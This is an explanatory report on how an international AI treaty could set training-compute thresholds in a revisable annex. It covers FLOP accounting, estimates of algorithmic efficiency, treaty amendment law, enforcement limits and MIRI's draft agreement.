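# Placing AI Training Compute Thresholds in a Revisable Treaty Annex

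## What a compute threshold is and why a treaty would keep it in an annex

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or ban applies. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, used to train an AI model. Engineers count these steps in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and several groups have published draft treaties under which states would ban or monitor training runs above a fixed figure.

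A fixed compute threshold goes out of date as researchers find ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations and chips become faster and cheaper. A limit that kept dangerous systems out of reach when the treaty was signed may no longer do so a few years later. States change treaties slowly, so there is interest in putting the number in an annex, a usually technical part of the treaty that the parties can often change by an easier procedure than the main text. How easy that procedure should be, and who should be able to block a change, are legal and political questions that can't be settled by computer science alone.

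### Counting the operations

The quantities are so large that everyone writes them as powers of ten. 10^24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros, and each step up in the exponent multiplies the amount by ten, so 10^26 is a hundred times 10^24, however close the two look on the page. An estimate of training compute needs four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

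Speed here means FLOP per second, which people often confuse with FLOP, the total number of operations performed. Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single NVIDIA A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. The example leaves out utilisation for simplicity. At 40 per cent utilisation, the chip would perform about 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP in a week.

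For an example on the scale of a treaty, take 1,000 of NVIDIA's later H100 chips, each capable of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, and run them at 40 per cent utilisation for 29 days, or 2.5 million seconds:

1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.5 million = 10^24 FLOP

At the rental price Heim and Koessler assume, $1.80 per chip per hour, that run costs about $1.25 million.

The result of this arithmetic depends on how fast the chips are assumed to run. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff have drafted an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, calculates in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that sixteen H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. This assumes the chips run at full speed throughout; at 40 per cent of full speed, they would need five years. Full speed is the cautious assumption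 for a treaty because it gives the shortest time in which a cheat could reach that total. Rules that cover hardware rather than training runs often state the size of a cluster in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100.

A developer can also estimate training compute from the model's design. The usual rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. By this rule, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 FLOP. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act provide for both hardware-based and architecture-based estimates, and an inspector who has both can check one against the other.

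There is less agreement about which operations to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from bulk data. Fine-tuning, the further training that follows, usually added about 1 per cent in the cases they knew of, and many firms may fine-tune the same model. A year later, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission that Heim co-authored, recommended a wider rule that counts all computation that directly contributes to changes in the parameters, with specific exclusions. By then developers had begun to release models specialised in reasoning, mostly without disclosing how they had divided the compute between stages. Changing the counting rule can change which models exceed a threshold even if the number stays the same, so a treaty that protects the number but leaves the counting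 rule to officials protects the threshold less than it seems to.

### Why drafters count compute

Negotiators want to limit capability. MIRI's drafters write that they would ideally place thresholds on capability directly, but that nobody knows what a model can do until someone has trained it, and by then it may be too late to contain. Compute, by contrast, can be estimated before training. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips and many millions of dollars, so companies have every reason to work out the amount of compute beforehand, as Heim and Koessler point out. A developer also can't easily game a compute threshold. With a given training method, a company that cuts its compute to stay under the threshold gets a weaker model, whereas it might lower its score on a particular test without making the model much less capable.

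Rival states also need a measure they can check from outside. A data-centre operator can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data, which companies and governments would refuse to hand over. However, MIRI's staff concede that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, and that large secret clusters would remain a problem.

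Compute is only a rough measure of danger, though. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss (the model's error in predicting data), loss with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is very strong. According to Erben and colleagues, the first two have weakened further as developers get more out of the computation a model uses when answering and out of training data that other models generate. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) argues that lawmakers use compute mainly because it is an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

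Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should serve only as a first filter. A model that crosses it goes on to notification and testing, and the test results determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. Under a treaty ban, setting the right threshold matters much more, because models above it are never trained and so can't be tested. Heim and Koessler also hold that, other things equal, stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. MIRI's drafters argue instead that the ban should start well below today's leading models, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs. The disagreement is over whether governments could still act after a dangerous model existed. If they could, Heim and Koessler's filter is enough; otherwise, the threshold must be right before training starts and remain right over time.

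To stay accurate, a threshold has to account for algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. A treaty could set the threshold in effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If methods have become three times as efficient, a run of 10^24 FLOP counts as 3 × 10^24. Heim and Koessler accept that effective compute tracks risk better than raw FLOP does, but it is much harder to measure, and states would argue about the multiplier.

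It is also unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. Rising efficiency is a reason to lower it. Falling chip prices are a reason to raise it, because they bring small firms under a rule meant for large ones, and so is evidence that models just above the threshold are harmless. Erben and colleagues would use the threshold to pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models, which would mean raising it as the leading companies spend more. If a treaty is meant to hold everyone below a fixed level of capability, the threshold has to fall. Drafters who let the number move in only one direction are therefore also choosing the threshold's purpose.

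### Main text, annex or decision

The simplest option is for the treaty's main text to state that no party shall permit a training run above 10^24 FLOP. Every parliament then sees the number before it approves the treaty, but the parties can change it only by formal amendment, which normally binds only the states that ratify it.

Putting the compute threshold in an annex lets the parties agree on a quicker procedure for changing it, which they must set out in a revision clause in the main text. Without one, they would have to amend the annex in the same way as the rest of the treaty, because it is legally just as much a part of it. The clause settles who may propose a change, how many states must support it, how much notice they get and how far the number may move.

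Alternatively, the main text can impose duties on training runs above "the threshold in force" and let a designated body set the figure. That body might be the conference of the parties, a regular meeting where all states bound by the treaty can make decisions under it, or a smaller panel of technical experts. This is the fastest arrangement, but legislatures would have to approve the treaty without knowing what the figure will be. Drafters can also combine methods. For instance, the annex could give an opening figure, the main text could set upper and lower limits, and a technical panel could propose changes for the conference to vote on.

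### The default law of amendment

If a treaty has no revision clause, the rules for amending it come from the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Under Article 39, the parties may amend a treaty by agreement. Article 40 gives every party to a multilateral treaty the right to be notified of a proposed amendment and to take part in negotiating it. It also says that the amending agreement does not bind a state that does not join it.

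Joining a formal treaty amendment usually requires ratification, which is slow because it runs through domestic politics. In the United States, the president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Elsewhere, a government has to find parliamentary time for a technical change that few voters have heard of. The amendment typically takes effect only once a minimum number of states have ratified it. The Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol, which set emission limits for 2013 to 2020, shows how long this can take. The parties adopted it in December 2012, and it entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of more than 6,000 over eight years.

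Besides being slow, amending the treaty itself can leave parties bound by different limits. Suppose the parties amend a limit of 10^24 FLOP down to 10^23, and states A and B ratify the change while C does not. The new limit applies between A and B, but the old one still applies between A and C, so a company in C may lawfully train a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which would be illegal in A. Unless it says otherwise, a state that joins later becomes a party to the amended treaty and also to the old version in its dealings with C. This is workable in a treaty about tariffs or extradition, where obligations run between pairs of states. It works badly for a training limit, because A's ratification does little to protect A from a model trained in C that is dangerous enough to ban.

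Article 41 allows some of the parties to modify a treaty among themselves, so long as they do not impair the rights of the others or defeat the treaty's purpose. A group of states could probably use it to adopt a stricter limit than the rest, but a private agreement to allow larger training runs would be much harder to defend.

### Changing a number without ratification

Articles 39 and 40 give way wherever a treaty provides otherwise, and treaty drafters have used that freedom for decades.

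An adjustment is a change to numbers already in a treaty. The meeting of the parties adopts it, and it then binds every party without ratification. The term comes from the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which lets the parties adopt an adjustment by vote if consensus fails. A state that loses the vote has to comply or leave the treaty.

Under tacit acceptance, a change takes effect unless enough states object by a deadline. A state that stays silent is treated as consenting, whereas under Article 40 it is treated as refusing. A government that hasn't ratified the change therefore no longer holds up the others, though a large enough group of objectors can still block it.

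An opt-out lets a state avoid a change to the annex by objecting in time, while the change binds everyone else. The 1946 whaling convention works this way. Norway objected to the 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling and resumed the hunt in 1993. Opt-outs make states more willing to sign, but they bring back the differing obligations that an annex might have avoided.

Indexing ties a legal number to a published measure, so that the number changes by formula without a decision at a meeting of the parties. The parties must still agree on the measure and on who publishes it. Whichever procedure they choose, there may be a blocking state, meaning a state or group of states whose refusal is enough to stop a revision. The treaty therefore also needs a fallback rule for what applies if the parties fail to agree on a new number. Without one, the old number stays in force, and a blocking state that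 prefers it can keep it by refusing any revision.

### The objection from consent

Many lawyers and legislators object on principle to changing the threshold this way. A treaty binds a state because the state consented, and in a democracy that consent usually requires a legislature's approval. If the legislature approved a threshold of 10^24 FLOP and a majority of other states later lowers it to 10^22, citizens may face penalties for conduct their representatives never voted to forbid. At the rental prices above, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.25 million and a run of 10^22 about $12,500, so the lower threshold would extend the rule from well-funded companies to university groups and some individuals.

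The usual reply is that the state did consent, because it ratified the revision procedure and its limits knowing that the number would change. Legislatures do much the same at home when they let a regulator set permitted levels of a pollutant. The reply is good when the limits are tight, for example if the conference can change the figure by no more than a factor of ten at a time, must give a year's notice, and can never go below a floor in the main text. It is much weaker when the power is open-ended, because a legislature can hardly have weighed consequences that nobody could have described to it.

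A US federal appeals court took this objection seriously in *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a case about exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide. It refused to treat later decisions of the Montreal Protocol's parties as law that American judges could enforce, reasoning that this would raise serious constitutional problems about handing lawmaking power to an international body. The case did not concern adjustments, but it suggests that a revised number may bind a country internationally and still have no force inside it until the legislature acts. Drafters would therefore do well to have each party pass a law in advance that refers to the annex as revised over time.

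### The position in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no treaty contains a compute threshold, but calls for international limits on AI have grown over the year. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. In September, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the growth of capabilities and that democratic governments should try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within hours. Support for a slower pace does not amount to support for a ban above a fixed compute threshold. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the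 Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legal "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, but called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. Governments have moved more cautiously. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office committed Britain to using its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use. The announcement does not mention a compute threshold.

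## How fast a fixed threshold goes out of date

### Which way the number should move

A threshold meant to pick out the leading models has to rise over time, while one meant to hold everyone below a fixed level of capability has to fall as algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, says that governments must lower the threshold once developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model without crossing it.

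A threshold for the leading models goes out of date as companies train on more compute. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP has stayed fixed while the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, a threshold must rise tenfold about every 20 months to stay level with the leading models.

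A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, and Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed that level by the end of 2028. They also forecast a steady median of 14 to 16 models a year for a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far.

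Suppose a treaty sets both its capability limit and its threshold for leading models at 10^25 FLOP. If algorithms improve threefold a year and leading training runs grow fourfold, then after three years the capability limit should be 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP and the threshold for leading models 6.4 × 10^26, about 1,700 times higher. A treaty that bans dangerous training and also requires reports on the leading models therefore needs two numbers in its annex, and a revision clause that lets them move in opposite directions.

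### The historical estimate

For a ban, the rate that matters is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. The most cited figure, about threefold a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper covers 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, all scored on how well they predicted the next token in standard collections of English text. Researchers call this score the loss and often report it on a different scale, as perplexity.

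Their starting point was a known scaling law for the loss L of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and the other constants are fitted to data. Ho and colleagues added time to the equation by assuming that better methods make each parameter and token count for more every year, so that a 2020 model behaves like a larger model from 2015. They then estimated from the data how fast this "effective" size had grown. Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, adding the growth rates for N and D gives the rate for compute.

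"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from roughly 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold. The paper compared about 90 versions of the equation used for the estimate, and the ten that predicted best gave nearly the same central estimate with an even wider interval.

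The estimate has gaps that matter for a treaty. It stops in 2023 and covers only pre-training. Developers also tended to adopt better methods and bigger budgets at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The equation can't separate better algorithms from better data either. The rate implies a 22,000-fold gain when compounded over about a decade, but Ho and colleagues saw no gain that large in their data. They also warned that they had no compelling evidence that a very small model could match a much larger one by using every modern technique.

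### Newer estimates, up to 60-fold a year

A year later, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced text prediction with test results. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability and difficulty, then related each model's capability score C to its training compute F:

C = k × log F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Estimating k required groups of models that differed in compute but not in method. Only three groups had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168 and Δb was 0.297, so the compute needed fell about sixfold a year.

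Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, small errors in it have large effects. The Llama 2 models gave a k of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly gain, while the Llama 3.1 models gave a k of 0.12 and a twentyfold gain. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it, so their full range runs from no gain to 50-fold. Tracking the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models raised the central estimate to ninefold.

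Barnett puts the range of published estimates at threefold to 60-fold a year. The top figure is from Aaron Scher, also of MIRI, who looked in 2025 at "catch-up" progress, meaning how fast the compute needed for a given level of capability falls after a leading model first reaches it. Later developers have an easier job because they know the goal is reachable, can copy published methods, and can often train on the leading model's outputs. Some of the gap between threefold and 60-fold therefore exists because researchers measured different things, and more data won't remove that part.

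The rate a treaty should assume depends on whether a model at the forbidden level already exists when the ban begins. If one does, states have to worry about others catching up with it. If not, there is no such model to copy, and a lower estimate of the rate probably fits better.

### Whether the gains depend on scale

Both of Ho's studies assume that a better algorithm improves efficiency by the same factor for everyone who uses it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption and found it wrong for the most important innovations.

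They first removed modern improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold difference. Adding estimates from the literature for improvements they hadn't tested kept the total under 100-fold, far below 22,000-fold. Next they trained two designs at a range of sizes: the LSTM, a standard design for language models before 2017, and the transformer, which has since replaced it. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one.

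Extended to the training budgets of 2023, these curves could account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data. The largest model tested had 29 million parameters, so this is a long extrapolation, and a small error in the slope of either curve would change the total a good deal.

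Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found a similar rate with a different method. They combined model recipes and data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or 1.9 times as efficient each year. They used only public recipes and data, so the figure excludes any gains from those that companies kept private.

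Gundlach and colleagues also showed that the measured rate depends on the baseline. When ever-larger models of the same modern design are compared with an LSTM, their efficiency appears to grow by about 63 per cent a year, but compared with an ordinary transformer it doesn't grow at all, because the advantage stays at twofold however large the models get. If the parties wanted to tie the threshold to a published efficiency rate, much as some treaties tie sums of money to inflation, they would also have to fix the baseline in the annex. Otherwise each state could argue for the baseline that produced the rate it wanted.

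A cap on training runs holds compute roughly constant, so gains that grow with scale would stop growing, which is encouraging for a treaty. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on compute, including legal ones, may slow algorithmic progress substantially, partly because researchers can't identify an idea that helps only at large scale until they test it at that scale.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects a smaller effect. The essay is about whether AI could rapidly improve its own software on a fixed stock of chips, which also requires measuring progress without growth in compute. In an example with invented numbers, a company triples its training compute in a year and calculates that its new methods are about three times as efficient as the old ones, but a comparison at the old scale would have given 2.5 times.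 A comparison across a decade exaggerates progress far more, because training runs grew so much in between. If Davidson is right, the parties could expect the threshold to go out of date somewhat more slowly under a cap, but they would still have to lower it regularly.

### The acceleration of 2026

All of these estimates rest on data from 2025 or earlier, but OpenAI's pre-training loss began to fall faster in 2026. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data, which cover 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026,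 7.1 times as fast.

That does not mean algorithmic efficiency is improving seven times as fast. Loss falls when a company uses more compute as well as when its methods get better, and the curve alone doesn't separate the two. A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the jump happened mostly because OpenAI, after failing for two years to scale up pre-training, solved the problem, applied its accumulated research at once and put its spare computing capacity to use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts that, but adds that OpenAI admits it tested on a small amount of data.

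The backlog explanation is plausible, and it would make the long-run average a better guide than the 2026 slope. But it still leaves a problem for a treaty, because if progress comes in bursts, a threshold based on the right average can be badly wrong for a year or two, and the parties may not meet in that time. More bursts may be coming. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a run of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

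### Working out the drift

Let T0 be the threshold on the day the treaty takes effect, g the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year, and t the number of years since. The amount of compute that gives the same capability is then

T(t) = T0 / g^t

and the time it takes to fall a hundredfold is ln 100 / ln g. The table starts from 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft agreement.

| Yearly gain (g) | Where the rate comes from | Equivalent after one year | Equivalent after three years | Time to fall a hundredfold |
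|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 6.2 years |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, text prediction | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.2 years |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, benchmarks | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 2.6 years |
| 10 | Industry rumours that Davidson mentions | 10^23 | 10^21 | 2.0 years |
| 60 | Top of the range in Barnett | 1.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^18 | 1.1 years |

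After three years of threefold yearly gains, the sixteen H100s in MIRI's example would need 27 days, instead of 730, to reach the capability that 10^24 FLOP gives at the start. With tenfold yearly gains they would need less than 18 hours, and with 60-fold gains about five minutes. The five-minute figure is hard to believe. A rate measured over a short period may not last three years, and the formula assumes that gains carry over in full to tiny training runs, which is in doubt given the work on scale. The formula is safest to use over a year or two and near the scale at which researchers measured the rate.

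Better hardware makes each operation cheaper, though it doesn't change how many operations a capability takes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with threefold annual algorithmic gains, that cuts the cost of a given capability by a factor of 3.9 a year. If rental prices fall with hardware costs, matching a training run that costs $1.25 million when the treaty takes effect would cost about $21,000 three years later. With tenfold annual algorithmic gains, it would cost less than $600. As the cost falls, the treaty must control the conduct of more people.

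Under the formula, the less often the parties revise the limit, the lower they have to set it. If they meet every two years and want the limit to hold until the day of the next meeting, they have to set it too low at the start by a factor of g², which is ninefold at a rate of three and a hundredfold at a rate of ten. For the first months, the treaty would forbid a good deal of harmless training. Errors in g also compound. Rates of three and ten give answers that differ by a factor of 3.3 after one year and 37 after three, so parties who can't agree on the rate have good reason to meet every year.

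### What a lower number cannot fix

Revising the threshold corrects only for the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Models also improve in ways that add little or nothing to the training compute counted toward the threshold.

Post-training, everything done to a model after pre-training, is the best documented of these. According to Lorica, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Mowshowitz infers from OpenAI's record that pre-training differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. On that reading, nearly all the company's progress in that time came from post-training and the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem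 at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence that progress accelerated on three of four measures of capability and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress would continue if pre-training quality, measured by perplexity, were frozen. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as among the best such models overall, with a confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models, especially once a cap has pushed them to put all their effort into post-training. Lorica reports that Anthropic has also raised the concern that a limit on pre-training gives companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning,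 which has safety problems of its own.

A treaty can count post-training compute towards the total. A broad counting rule would catch the largest reinforcement-learning runs but miss improvements that need few operations, such as a better set of practice problems.

A training threshold does not cover the compute a model uses while answering. An operator can get better results from a finished model by letting it work on a problem for longer, without further training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, but with much higher running costs. Those costs offer some protection. As Barnett notes, if a model needs a great deal of computing to reach a dangerous level this way, only large clusters can provide it, and inspectors may already be watching those.

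Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, breaks the link between compute and capability. A developer might use 10^22 FLOP to train a small model on answers from a model that took 10^26, and the small model's training total would include only the 10^22. For this reason, Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their 2025 estimate of algorithmic progress. A treaty could require developers to add a share of the stronger model's compute, but inspectors would have to establish where the training data came from, which is much harder than counting chip-hours.

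Lowering the threshold also does not affect models that already exist. If the parties lower it after someone has trained a dangerous model, they prevent others from repeating the work but leave that model in use. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, and Barnett doubts that any state could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

The parties could switch to a different measure, as export-control officials did when their measures of computer performance stopped working. Pachocki proposes that developers compare models by perplexity and base shared safety standards on it. Perplexity would reflect the algorithmic gains in pre-training that a raw FLOP count misses. However, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pre-training loss does not depend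 on reinforcement learning at all. Scores also vary with the test data and with how a model splits text into tokens, so states would have to agree on a common test and give inspectors access to the models, neither of which is required for counting compute.

### How low the number can go

Lowering a threshold is useful only while somebody can enforce it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, enforcement will fail at finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They expect inspectors to keep control of known facilities, where inspectors monitor each chip individually. Tracking new chips should also remain possible, because very few factories make them.

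Koopmanschap and Barten put the turning point at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, a facility that draws around ten megawatts. Inspectors could find most facilities above that size that nobody is trying to hide. As data centres get smaller, they look more like other commercial buildings, detection becomes much less reliable, and the number of places to check multiplies. They cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above ten megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. They acknowledge that their turning point rests on a single analysis of public information. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and a determined state might hide a larger one.

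At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform 10^24 FLOP in about three days and 10^26 in less than ten months. A limit of 10^24 is therefore already far too low for inspectors to enforce just by looking for large buildings. They would have to know where the chips are. The parties can keep lowering the limit with some effect if states have tracked nearly all the chips, but if a large stock is missing, a lower limit mainly binds those who declared theirs.

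Lowering the threshold below what the parties can enforce would forbid more training without preventing it. Suppose the parties believed they could enforce a limit of 10^22 FLOP but nothing lower. A threshold that started at 10^24 FLOP and was cut to keep pace with algorithmic efficiency would reach that floor in 4.2 years if efficiency grew threefold a year, in two years if it grew tenfold, and in 1.1 years if it grew 60-fold. A faster voting procedure would not give the parties more time, but slower algorithmic progress would, and better chip tracking might by lowering the floor. Barnett concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some AI research as well as training.

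## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, released in November 2025, is the most detailed published draft and would restrict both AI training and AI research. It describes how the United States and China could lead other states in halting work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) argue for it in a conference paper of the same title, but concede that governments don't yet have the political will to sign it. For now, the draft is useful mainly as a worked example of the clauses such a treaty would need, including a procedure for changing its compute thresholds.

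Two versions of the agreement are online, with very different rules for revision. The older one, MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The November 2025 agreement is the current text. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, still presents it as the institute's example, and the July 2026 conference paper keeps the same thresholds and refers readers to the November report for the agreement's articles.

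### The three thresholds

Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold) and any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. A developer planning a run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must report it in advance, give officials supervised access to the code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) need no report or approval.

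The limit of 10^24 FLOP was below the compute used to train the leading models when the drafters chose it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI estimated that 50 to 100 existing models exceeded the limit. The drafters expected models below the limit to be safe with the algorithms of the time, and they wanted a margin for better algorithms. MIRI calls the choice a gamble. The margin was thin because threefold yearly progress in algorithms would close the gap to DeepSeek-V3 in one year, and the drafters imagined the agreement taking effect one or two years after they wrote it.

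The draft's articles don't set out a standard for choosing a new compute limit, so the choice could depend on what officials want the agreement to achieve. Officials worried about jobs might want every new model to be weaker than those that existed before the agreement, in which case they would cut the limit whenever efficiency rose. MIRI's staff want only to prevent superintelligence or something comparably dangerous. Officials with that aim might leave the limit unchanged until a test result alarmed them.

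The post-training limit deals with existing models, many of which have openly released weights (trained parameters). States can't stop people from running those models, but they could stop anyone from improving them with large amounts of further training. Article II therefore counts all training on a pre-agreement model as post-training. However, the limit applies to each run, and neither Article II nor Article IV makes clear whether several runs on the same model count together. If they don't, a developer could give an old model ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP, nine times the limit in total, provided the inspectors approved each one.

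The Monitored Threshold is 10^22 FLOP, which sixteen H100s take about a week to reach. Hobbyists are therefore unlikely to cross it by accident, and models trained at that scale had so far appeared innocuous. By monitoring runs above the threshold, officials would also learn how much capability a given amount of compute yields, which they need to know before they can revise the thresholds.

All three thresholds depend on how Article II defines FLOP. Chips perform more operations per second when they work with less precise numbers. The definition counts the operations the chip performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever total is higher, so a developer can't get under a limit by switching formats. The officials who may propose a new threshold may also propose a new definition.

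### Numbers in the main text

The draft's threshold figures are in the main text rather than an annex. MIRI put them there for clarity and accepts that a real treaty might leave such details out, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left inspection details to separate agreements between each state and the International Atomic Energy Agency. In the November version, the figures appear only in the Article II definitions, and Article IV uses the defined terms, so negotiators could move the figures to an annex by rewriting three definitions.

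The draft agreement is unclear about whether changing a compute threshold in Article II requires an amendment. Article XIV defines an amendment as a revision to the main body and articles of the agreement, which would seem to cover a figure in Article II. But it also lets the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert organisation, change specific definitions relevant to the training limits without an amendment. The power over definitions is more specific, so it probably prevails, though a state that opposed a new threshold could argue otherwise.

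### An ordinary revision

The Technical Body works under a Director-General, who serves a four-year term. An Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, appoints the Director-General and oversees the work.

Suppose a company reports a planned run of 5 × 10^22 FLOP and trains the model after inspectors approve it. Under Article XIII, the Technical Body may then test the model at its own facility or in a monitored data centre. If the model does as well as one that took 5 × 10^23 FLOP when the agreement began, training has become ten times as efficient, and the Strict Threshold now permits models it was meant to prevent. Under Article III, the Director-General can propose cutting the limit to 10^23 FLOP, and Article IV authorises the Technical Body to make the change by that procedure. Unless either Council member vetoes the change, the new limit binds every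 party without ratification. The other parties have no vote, though they may recommend amendments, which the Council must consider but need not adopt.

The draft is unclear about whether the Council has to approve the change or merely refrain from vetoing it. Article XIV makes the Technical Body's power over definitions subject to a Council veto, which suggests that the change takes effect unless the Council objects, and MIRI describes the procedure that way in its summary. Under Article III, however, the Director-General only proposes changes, and all of the Council's "proactive" decisions need consensus. According to the notes to Article XIV, relaxing a threshold also requires consensus.

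Under either reading, each of the two states can block a change it opposes. But if a government stays silent because it is distracted, divided or unwilling to refuse in public, the new limit takes effect if silence is enough, while the old one stays if the Council must approve. The draft sets no deadline for a veto, so if silence counts as consent, nobody can be sure when a change has become final. MIRI suggests that negotiators could borrow language from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has an easier procedure for technical changes than for amendments.

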